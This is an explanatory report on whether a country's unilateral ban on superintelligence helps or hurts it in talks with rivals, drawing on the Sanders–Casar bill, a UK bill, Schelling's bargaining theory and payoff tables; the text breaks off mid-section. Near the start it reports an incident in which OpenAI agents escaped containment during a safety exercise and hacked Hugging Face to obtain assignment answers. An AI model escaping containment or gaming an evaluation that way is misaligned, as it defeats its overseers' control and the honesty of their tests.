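# Whether a country that bans its own advanced AI gains or loses bargaining power

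## The bans being proposed and the talks they would affect

A country that bans its own work on superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) changes its position in talks with any rival that has no such ban, but it is much less clear whether that position becomes stronger or weaker. For example, if the US Congress banned superintelligence, the Chinese government might have more reason to sign a treaty banning it everywhere, or it might have less.

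Some commentators expect a ban to strengthen American negotiators. They can cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a negotiator sometimes gains by visibly giving up freedom of choice. Others think the United States would be giving up, for nothing in return, something it could have traded for Chinese restraint. A third group would write the law so that it applies only while China holds back too. Much depends on whom a ban binds and whether anything China does can lift it. Legislators in London and Washington introduced bills about two weeks apart in September 2026, but neither has become law.

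### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. In the announcement, Sanders cited a recent incident in which, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment.

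The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill from early September, gives two definitions for the permanent ban, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which the sponsors say includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

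Accounts of the text as introduced set a slightly higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) also uses "exceeds" where the summary uses "match or exceed". An AI that only matched a person at most office work would therefore be covered by the summary's wording but not by the later wording. Both definitions are broader than superintelligence as this report uses the term, which requires surpassing humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

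The bill's broadest provision is a separate ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, quotes this wording. Sanders and Casar list six such traits and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, inside a company or outside it. The traits include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions.

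The sponsors said in September that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw what the leading labs are building now. Reason means this as an objection, but it also shows how big a step the bill would be, because Congress would be stopping work already under way as well as giving up a machine that nobody has built yet.

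The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, the same figure the European Union's AI Act uses to identify the general-purpose models it regulates most strictly. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, as Stan explains, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get its approval before releasing a model to the public.

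An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built, so the government could not keep a banned system for later use.

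The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. The ban would take effect even if these efforts had not yet succeeded. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported.

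Exceptions would be among the most important features for bargaining, but the sponsors' summary includes none. It has no provision that suspends the ban if China continues, no presidential waiver, and no expiry date. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt the construction of AI data centers, does link American policy to foreign laws. It would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws, but that condition only limits what other countries may buy and does not release American companies from any restriction.

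It is less certain whether the ban would bind the government itself. The summary uses the phrase "no person or entity" and does not mention the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and prison and dissolution are punishments for people and companies. American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The bill's definitions could therefore matter a great deal, because a Chinese official would have good reason to treat a ban on OpenAI and Anthropic differently from one that also covered the Pentagon.

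The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. ABC News said it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress when it appeared, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it and some of the industry's leaders were asking for guardrails. If Congress does not pass the bill, S. 5493, before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it to try again.

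In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. A day later Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on that alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. The September bill would be a poor template in one respect because, as Reason points out, it uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

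Other legislators would control particular models without a general ban. A 2025 Senate bill (text on congress.wiki) would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they met requirements such as disclosing how they trained it. Companies that violated this would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for legislation. The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system in the United Kingdom.

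Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking the government to support it. The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" behind it. ControlAI, a campaign group, published the letter.

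The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach. A backbencher's bill rarely gets through the Commons unless ministers give it time, so the refusal made this one unlikely to pass. The Commons had scheduled the next debate on it, the second reading, for November 13.

Most of these legislators are worried about a race between the United States and China, and a British ban would stop neither country. The signatories seem to accept this, since their letter pairs the domestic law with a diplomatic campaign, much as Sanders and Casar do. But an American ban would halt the country that is ahead, so it raises the bargaining question most directly.

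### Where the US–China talks stand

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for his meeting with President Trump, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

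Trump's public position was far from either. At the United Nations that week he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described the technology as a race in which the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", but he had decided to use "superintelligence" for AI in general because, he said, "artificial" makes it sound fake. An American official who promises to win at superintelligence, or to talk to China about it, may therefore just mean AI in general.

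Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the US side had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents as outcomes of the September summit.

The two presidents discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what these were. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the meeting contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree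 on human control of military SI* (2026).

The governments have a forum and some shared language, but the most concrete promise from Shenzhen rests on one official's word. None of this limits how capable an AI either country may build, and an American ban would come during talks that have barely addressed the subject.

### The terms of the bargain

The dispute over the effects of such a ban uses a few terms from bargaining theory, which are easier to follow in a small example. Ann and Ben run bakeries on opposite sides of a street. Both open on Sundays and split the trade, making $150 each. Each values a free Sunday at $200, so each would prefer that both shops close. But neither wants to close alone and lose regular customers to the other, so both keep opening.

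If the talks fail, they go on as before, with $150 each. That is their **walk-away outcome**. Closing together is better for both, and so are some less even deals. For example, Ann could pay Ben $30 to agree and still have $170. Either could pay the other up to $50 before the person paying would do better by walking away. The **bargaining range** is the set of deals that both prefer to no deal.

The range changes when either side's walk-away outcome changes. Suppose Ben finds a way to make $190 from a Sunday when both shops open. He will now refuse any deal that leaves him with less than that, so the most Ann can ask him to pay drops from nearly $50 to nearly $10. Ben has gained **leverage**, which is the ability to get better terms, or a deal at all, by changing what the other side expects.

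Now suppose Ann signs a contract to rent her shop to a choir every Sunday for a year, with a heavy penalty if she turns the singers away, and shows Ben the contract. She has made a **self-binding commitment**, a visible step that makes one of her own future choices impossible or costly. It is **credible**, meaning that Ben believes it, because the penalty is larger than anything she could earn by opening. A "Closed on Sundays" sign in her window would also be visible, but it wouldn't be credible because Ben knows she could take it down in a minute.

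Ann's contract holds whatever Ben does. A law that holds whatever the rival does is an **unconditional ban**. Ann could instead have asked for a clause that lets her cancel as soon as Ben opens on a Sunday. A law that similarly starts, continues or lapses depending on what the rival does is a **conditional ban**. The event that starts or ends the ban, in this case Ben opening on a Sunday, is the **trigger**.

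The comparison is inexact in at least two ways. Ann can look across the street, but neither Washington nor Beijing can easily see what the other's laboratories are training. There are also no agreed dollar figures for the outcomes of a race to superintelligence. Some people think the winner would gain lasting dominance and others think everyone would lose, so they have very different ideas of what each country gets if the talks fail.

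The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act describe its permanent provisions as an unconditional ban. The pause ends once the new department has its staff and rules, regardless of what China does.

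## Schelling's argument for tying one's own hands

Thomas Schelling had the idea in graduate school that a negotiator could gain by giving up choices. He then spent five years in Europe and Washington negotiating over foreign aid and military matters, and kept seeing the idea at work, as he recalled in a short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. He published the argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and reprinted it as the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), first published in 1960.

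The essay is about bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, such as haggling over the price of a house. If both sides know the bargaining range, each knows that the other would accept any price inside it rather than lose the deal, so nothing in the situation settles the price. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He thought one side could settle the price by deliberately and permanently giving up some of its own choices.

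### The house sale

In Schelling's example, a buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Schelling doesn't specify the seller's limit, but suppose she would accept $16,000 or more. If the buyer announces that he will never pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000.

The buyer makes his claim true by betting a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, in a contract that he cannot cancel and a court would enforce. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. At a price of $16,001, the house would cost him $21,001 in total. It is worth only $20,000 to him, so he would rather go without. Once the seller has seen the contract, she can take $16,000 or keep the house. She accepts the offer unless she is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

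Any forfeit above $4,000 would also work. If the buyer pays a price *p* above $16,000 and forfeits *F*, he is left with $20,000 − *p* − *F*, which is less than $4,000 − *F*. When *F* is more than $4,000, he would lose money by buying at any such price, so he does better to walk away. With a forfeit of $3,000, he would still pay up to $17,000. A seller who worked this out could hold out for nearly that much, and the buyer would spend almost $20,000, including the forfeit. He would have done better with no bet and an ordinary compromise at $18,000.

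Schelling pointed out that the seller can counter even the larger bet. She can offer the third party, say, $100 to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, she will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing, so the third party does better to accept. Once the bet is off, the buyer would again pay up to $20,000.

The bet is weak because the forfeit only moves money from one person to another, so the buyer, seller and third party can agree to move it differently if they can all talk to each other. The bet is harder to undo if the third party is hard to reach, or if the buyer bets with so many people that the seller cannot negotiate with them all. In a footnote, Schelling imagined firms that would specialise in similar contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

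### A law that Congress will not change in time

A government can get the same help from its legislature. Schelling's example was American negotiations with other countries over tariff cuts or their use of American aid. If the executive branch is free to agree to anything, it may concede one point after another, because its partners know, or stubbornly believe, that the United States would rather give way than end the talks. But if a law limits what the executive may accept, and Congress clearly will not meet again in time to change it, the executive has a firm position and its partners can see why.

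This passage is the closest the essay comes to describing a statute like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but the law in it is meant specifically to stop the executive from conceding. The example also depends on Congress being out of session. If Congress is in session, it can amend the law during the talks, and the other side will know that.

Union leaders use a similar tactic when they stir up their members before wage talks. Suppose they convince the members that the company can pay $2, and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less. If the company then offers $1.60, the leaders can't accept without risking their own positions.

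The commitment works only if the other side knows about it. A buyer who bets in secret gives up flexibility and gains nothing. He must also have no easy way out, and he must commit before the seller does. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, the buyer wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already sworn to $19,000.

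If the buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign an oath before the other's letter arrives. The buyer then cannot pay more than $16,000, the seller cannot take less than $19,000, and the house stays unsold, although both would have been happy with $17,500. A person who cannot receive messages may have an advantage here. News of the other side's oath cannot stop him from swearing his own, so the other side knows it can prevent a deadlock only by not swearing one.

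A single commitment can be enough to prevent a deal. If the seller's real minimum were $17,000, the buyer's bet would prevent the sale. Schelling warned that in all his examples, a party that committed itself risked demanding more than the other side could concede. He also thought that neither side could be sure how strong a commitment was.

Schelling noted that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion. A government that doesn't answer to a public may also try to keep the talks secret, so that voters on the other side never learn what their negotiators demanded or gave up. Beijing could try this in talks with Washington, but a statute that Congress had debated in public would be hard to keep secret.

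The other side can also weaken a commitment by disputing what its terms mean. If union leaders have pledged to win a raise that matches "productivity", the company can point out that the word has several meanings, so that members can no longer tell whether their leaders have kept the pledge. A ban on superintelligence could be weakened in the same way, because published definitions of the term differ so much.

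### Threats and promises

The house bet fixes in advance what the buyer will do, while a threat fixes how someone will react. In the book's fifth chapter, Schelling uses "threat" only for reactions that the person would rather not carry out when the time came. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat, and he may well doubt it because she would rather not shoot.

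To make a threat believable, a player needs to commit to it, and the penalty for breaking the commitment has to be larger than the gain from breaking it. In one of Schelling's examples, a player would gain 2 by going back on his word. With a penalty of 1, he would still go back on it, but would gain only 1. Only a penalty above 2 would convince the other player that he would keep his word.

Schelling compares commitment to a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. If the other driver realises this, he has to give way, because only he can now prevent a crash. The tactic leaves the final choice to the other side but makes giving way the better option. It works badly on someone who has already acted, and Schelling wrote that the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat.

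Vague threats are also weak. Once someone has crossed the line, both sides would prefer to avoid the punishment, and they will use any ambiguity to agree that nobody crossed it. Schelling therefore wanted to tie threats to acts that everyone can see, even if those acts are harmless. For example, a rule might punish people for carrying weapons rather than using them. A man who is likely to kick a dog should face a small penalty for each step he takes towards it. The same advice would apply to the trigger of a conditional ban.

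A promise is a commitment to the other side, which can enforce it or let the promiser off. The legal "right" to be sued allows companies to borrow money and sign contracts. Where no court can help, a promise may be impossible to make. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can think of a way to make the promise binding. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him if he talked.

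Arms agreements have a similar problem. If a government cannot detect cheating, it cannot enforce the other side's promise, however severe the punishment would be. Schelling's partial remedy was to divide a promise into small steps. Two people might each agree to send the Red Cross $1 million on condition that the other does too, but whoever pays second will be tempted to keep the money. If they take turns sending small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. This helps only if each can see what the other has sent.

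### What later models and an experiment add

Schelling argued mostly through examples. Economists later built formal models of the tactic, and many studied how useful a commitment is when it might not hold.

*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes an early model that Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Two people dividing a sum of money announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the sum, each person privately learns how much they would lose by backing down. They then decide, again at the same time, whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer. If both stand firm, there is no deal.

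Crawford showed that two rational people can fail to reach a deal in this way. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), this risk becomes unavoidable in Crawford's model when backing down is unlikely to carry a heavy penalty. This is surprising, since weak commitments sound harmless. A plausible explanation is that both people risk a bold demand because each expects that the other will probably give way.

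Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, studied bargaining in which people can back down from their demands but suffer a penalty for it. He found that a bargainer's share rises with the penalty she would suffer for each further concession. A union leader who would lose his job for accepting a small raise may therefore be a strong negotiator.

Dutta derives a similar result in a simpler model. Each dollar of retreat from an announced demand costs the first bargainer an extra *k*₁ dollars and the second an extra *k*₂. The largest share the first can get in equilibrium is (1 + *k*₁)/(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂). If both costs are $1, each bargainer gets between a third and two thirds of the money. If the first bargainer's cost rises to $3 and the other's stays at $1, the first gets between 60% and 80%.

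A bargainer who ties their own hands can still demand too much. The more they demand, the less is left for the other side, who may then prefer no deal to accepting what is left and facing the consequences of backing down. A greedy demand can therefore make the other side's refusal more credible.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen returned to the problem of deadlock in 2008. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, they found that both sides may be unable to avoid making aggressive and incompatible commitments if they can attempt them only before the talks and the attempts sometimes fail. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, both will succeed a quarter of the time, and in those cases there will be no deal.

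Even a commitment that will probably fail can be useful. In the basic model of Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, each side announces a price and tries to commit to it, even though it has only a small chance of being bound. If that chance is 5% for each side, both are bound at the same time in only one case out of 400, so a slightly bolder demand carries little risk. As the chances shrink towards zero, the price settles at a point that depends on which side is more likely to be bound.

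In the house sale, the buyer and seller are dividing the $4,000 between $16,000 and $20,000. If they haggle equally well and neither minds risk, Tatur's formula puts the price near $18,000 when they are equally likely to be stuck, and near $17,000 when the buyer is three times as likely to be stuck as the seller. Tatur also finds that it matters how often a party loses anything by breaking a commitment, but that beyond a certain point the size of the loss often makes no difference.

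Tatur's main real-world example is Greece in 2015. That May, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, told Greeks there was no chance the government would back down on pensions and labour rules. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that broke almost all of his "red lines" in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Tatur suggests that Tsipras announced them because a tough start might still improve the final compromise. That may be right, but the episode cannot show it because nobody knows what terms Greece would have got without the red lines.

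Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the tactic in a laboratory with a version of the ultimatum game. In the ordinary game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so in theory the proposer can keep nearly everything. Chlass and Miettinen let responders commit beforehand to rejecting proposals. A responder who is the only one able to commit has the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game, because she can name the terms and leave the other person to take them or get nothing.

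Responders did use this power, but less than the theory predicts, and their demands were less aggressive than those proposers usually make. The results support the direction of Schelling's argument but not its full strength, at least among people in a laboratory, who may care more about fairness than rival governments do.

### What a ban gives up

In all of these models, people commit to a demand, and the commitment does not improve what the other side gets if the talks fail. A country that bans its own work on superintelligence would change the outcome of failed talks, because without the ban it would respond to failure by racing. The ban would also leave the country as free to make concessions as it was before.

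The house buyer could make the same kind of commitment by betting $5,000 that he *will* own the house by the end of the month. The seller can see this bet just as clearly, he cannot cancel it, and he made it before she committed to anything. But walking away would now cost him $5,000, so he would pay up to $25,000 for a house he values at $20,000, and she can raise her price. The bet weakens him because he has given up the option to leave, rather than the option to concede, as Schelling's buyer did.

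A law that forbids the president to sign any AI treaty that lacks, for example, on-site inspections would be closer to the original bet. It would rule out a concession but keep the option to race, which the American bill would remove.

That does not settle whether a ban would help, because a ban may change what a rival wants to do even though it cannot force the rival to accept a price. In the bakery example, Ann's contract with the choir worked like a ban because she gave up opening on Sundays. A free Sunday is worth $200 to Ben. If he can make $250 as the only baker open on the street, he will stay open and welcome her contract. If he can make only $180, perhaps because fewer people shop on a half-closed street, he will close too.

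Two tables with invented payoffs show the same thing for countries. The first number in each cell is the American payoff. In both tables, each country gets 3 if both halt and 1 if both race, and a country that halts alone gets 0. The tables differ only in what a country gets from racing alone.

Table A: a lone racer gets 4

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
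| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Table B: a lone racer gets 2

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Table A is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1. An unconditional American ban removes the bottom row, in which the United States races. China then gets 3 if it halts and 4 if it races, so it races, and the United States gets 0 instead of 1.

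The ban also worsens the terms of any later treaty for the United States in table A. Suppose that the countries can compensate each other, as Ann and Ben could. Before the ban, each gets 1 if talks fail and 3 from a joint halt, so the United States could ask China for a payment of up to 2 without leaving China worse off than it would be with no deal. After the ban, China gets 4 if talks fail, so it would want a payment of at least 1 to halt. The United States, which otherwise gets 0, would be willing to pay up to 3. They could still reach a deal, but the United States would have to pay China for a halt that China might have paid for before the ban.

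In table B the same ban has the opposite effect. China gets 3 if it halts and only 2 if it races, so it halts, and both countries get 3. If they had already trusted each other to halt, the ban would have added nothing. The ban helps when each expects the other to race. Halting alone is the worst outcome, so without the ban both would race, although neither wants to.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, discusses a game with the same structure, in which two people approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. Either kind of relationship can last, because each person is responding sensibly to what they expect from the other. Myerson concludes that people stuck in the aggressive relationship need somebody with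 authority to change everyone's expectations at once. His players choose at the same time, but if one could visibly commit to being friendly first, the other would do best to be friendly too.

The commitment can work without being certain to hold. Suppose China thinks there is a probability *p* that the United States will really halt. In table B, China can expect 3*p* from halting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Halting is better when *p* is above one half, so China only needs to think the ban is more likely than not to hold. In table A, halting still gives China 3*p*, but racing gives it 1 + 3*p*. Racing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so more confidence in the American ban would not change China's choice.

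Schelling drew a similar pair of tables, and in his terms an unconditional ban is a unilateral promise. In one table such a promise is enough, because the other side can then safely choose the outcome that is best for both. In the other table it fails, because both sides have to make promises if they choose at the same time, and if they take turns, the side that goes second has to promise to do its part on condition that the first side has done so.

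He also gave an example that is closer to a ban on superintelligence than the house sale is. A country is about to acquire a weapon that would make a surprise attack certain to succeed. Its enemy knows this and may strike first while it still has a chance. Schelling wrote that the country may then have good reason to renounce the weapon unilaterally, "if there is any possible way to do so". Renunciation works here because the enemy would be striking out of fear. If the enemy mainly wanted such a weapon for itself, it might see the renunciation as an opportunity.

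The tables simplify by assuming that each country chooses only once and that neither starts ahead. In reality, the United States has a lead, and either country might resume in secret. The two countries may also value the outcomes differently, so the United States could have the payoffs in table A while China has those in table B. China's response to a ban depends only on its own payoffs.

In that case the United States would race no matter what China did. China would know this and would race too, since the alternative is to halt alone. American assurances would not help, because China could see that the United States would gain by breaking them. If China believed an American ban would hold, it would no longer expect the United States to race, so it would halt, and each country would get 3 instead of 1. If instead China is the country that would gain most from racing alone, it will race no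 matter what the United States does, and an American ban will lower the American payoff from 1 to 0.

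## The case that a ban strengthens a negotiating hand

Most people campaigning for a ban on superintelligence want it because they think the technology would escape human control, and they expect diplomats to win a treaty by other means. Campaigners rarely defend the ban as a bargaining tactic, so anyone arguing that it would give American negotiators leverage has to build the case from scattered remarks, Schelling's theory and one paper on the game the two countries are playing.

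### Who claims what

The sponsors of the American bill base their case on the danger of superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from his Senate office, Sanders calls for a ban "at home and around the world" on systems that humanity cannot fully control. He doesn't say that an American ban would make a global one easier to negotiate. He had already asked Trump and Xi in May to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, so he evidently doesn't think a treaty has to wait for an American law.

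ControlAI, the group behind the British campaign, supports national bans but makes a similar argument for them. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, Leahy and Alfour write that a country benefits from banning superintelligence unilaterally, because an uncontrollable system that could stage a coup threatens the country that builds it. They oppose a US-only ban on new data centres, calling it "unilateral disarmament" and a "leap of faith". They want measures like that to come through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

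Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also argues for an international agreement. Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, thinks progress in one country helps in the next, but through persuasion rather than bargaining power. The group started with no supporters in Britain. Once dozens of British lawmakers took the risk seriously, it could tell legislators in Canada, Germany and the United States about them, which Miotti says makes other lawmakers slightly easier to win over. All four countries are democracies whose legislators a campaign group can lobby, so their example is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond.

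The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that a halt must cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their list of steps governments could take immediately includes hotlines to Beijing, tracking of AI chips and a federal team to assess models, but no domestic ban.

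*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) comes closest to a theory of leverage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country will not build superintelligence if it believes its rival won't. An American ban could give a rival that belief, although they prefer inspections and promises that bind each side only if the other complies.

### Less for the rival to fear

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments care above all about survival. They then consider how an American project would look to China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who took this seriously would have a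 reason to race, and perhaps to attack American data centres before the project was finished.

If a country is building superintelligence because it fears that a rival will, a ban by the rival would remove that reason. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It thinks the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Suppose China faces the same choice with the same numbers. If an American ban lowers China's estimate of the danger from the United States from 20% to 5%, China is safer holding back than taking the 10% risk of building.

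Their payoff table ranks the outcomes in the same order as table B above, but a joint halt is worth more. Each country gets 10 if both halt and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that halts alone gets 0. If China thinks there is a probability *p* that the United States will halt, it can expect 10*p* from halting and, as in table B, 1 + *p* from racing. China does better to halt when *p* is above one ninth, compared with one half in table B, so even a law that it gave only a 20% chance of lasting could be enough. Katzke and Futerman use the same reasoning to argue that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

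All of this assumes that China would rather halt together with the United States than race alone. Katzke and Futerman base the assumption on three dangers of a race: war, loss of control, and a concentration of power inside the winning country. But an American ban could reduce all three for China. They say that competition makes countries build AI before they have adequate controls, and China would face much less competition if the United States had stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would raise the chances of a Taiwan crisis turning into war, and that risk might be lower if only one country were racing. Katzke and Futerman's main worry about concentrated power is the end of liberal democracy, which would not deter the Chinese Communist Party, although its leaders might fear whichever official controlled the AI.

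The ban gives China less reason to race out of fear, but it also makes racing safer. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether China wants superintelligence for protection or for dominance. Katzke and Futerman assume it wants protection.

Supporters of a ban can reply that a country that has halted can still punish one that hasn't. The MIRI draft would let members use sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If China expected this, racing alone would still be dangerous for it. Much of the deterrence would then come from the threats, which the United States could make without a ban. But it would be hard to tell China that any superintelligence project is intolerable while American companies were running several.

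### A promise kept in advance

If an American president offers to halt advanced AI development on the condition that China does too, China has to believe that, after it signs, the president will make some of the richest companies in the world abandon their main project. If a ban were already in force, those companies would have stopped, and Chinese negotiators could respond to an existing halt rather than a promised one.

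The sponsors' complaint about the AI companies shows why a promise alone is weak. Meta and OpenAI have said they would stop development if they could no longer make their technology safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to Sanders's Senate office, none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up, and the bill would hold them to their word. A company can now break its promise with little consequence, but under the bill it would face dissolution and its managers could go to prison.

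Katzke and Futerman doubt that governments can bind themselves in this way. They argue that a commitment fully solves the problem only if it makes restraint a country's best choice even when the rival races, and they think no realistic commitment between states could do that when survival is at stake. A statute would hardly stop a president who believed China was about to win, and it is also unclear how long any such law would last.

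Still, the ban would apply mostly to companies and their staff, for whom prison is a very large penalty. Investors would take their money elsewhere and research teams would break up, so a government that wanted to resume would need time to rebuild. On Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, China also doesn't have to regard the ban as unbreakable, only to think that the chance of a real halt is better than one in nine.

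A more practical difficulty is that China would have to see that the companies had stopped. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI treaty, Scher (2025) asks how the United States would know that Chinese citizens had handed in their AI chips if China ordered them to. Chinese officials would have the same trouble checking compliance with an American law.

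Scher thinks large data centres would be easy to find. One H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Small sites and secret research are much harder to detect. Inspectors could interview the leading researchers, since Scher estimated that the top AI companies had only one or two thousand technical staff. But he warned that interviews would stop working if AIs did most of the research. METR's November estimate of how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that this problem is pressing.

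To deal with secret projects, the MIRI draft gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours and offers asylum to whistleblowers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as its sponsors summarise it, gives Chinese inspectors no access. Congress could add a provision inviting them, but American officials might worry about what else the inspectors would learn.

Katzke and Futerman think that worry is manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work and no part of the economy would depend on it yet. Their argument was more plausible when they wrote it. The bill's sponsors say today's models already have some of the traits it would ban, so inspectors would have to examine systems that companies and armed forces are using.

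### Ruling out a weak treaty

A ban might also protect the United States from its own negotiators. This argument is closest to Schelling's example of the tariff talks, in which a law kept the executive branch from conceding too much. Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the main danger to AI safety is that another country might set the world's rules. A negotiator with that priority might be content with a treaty that let both countries build superintelligence under American safety rules.

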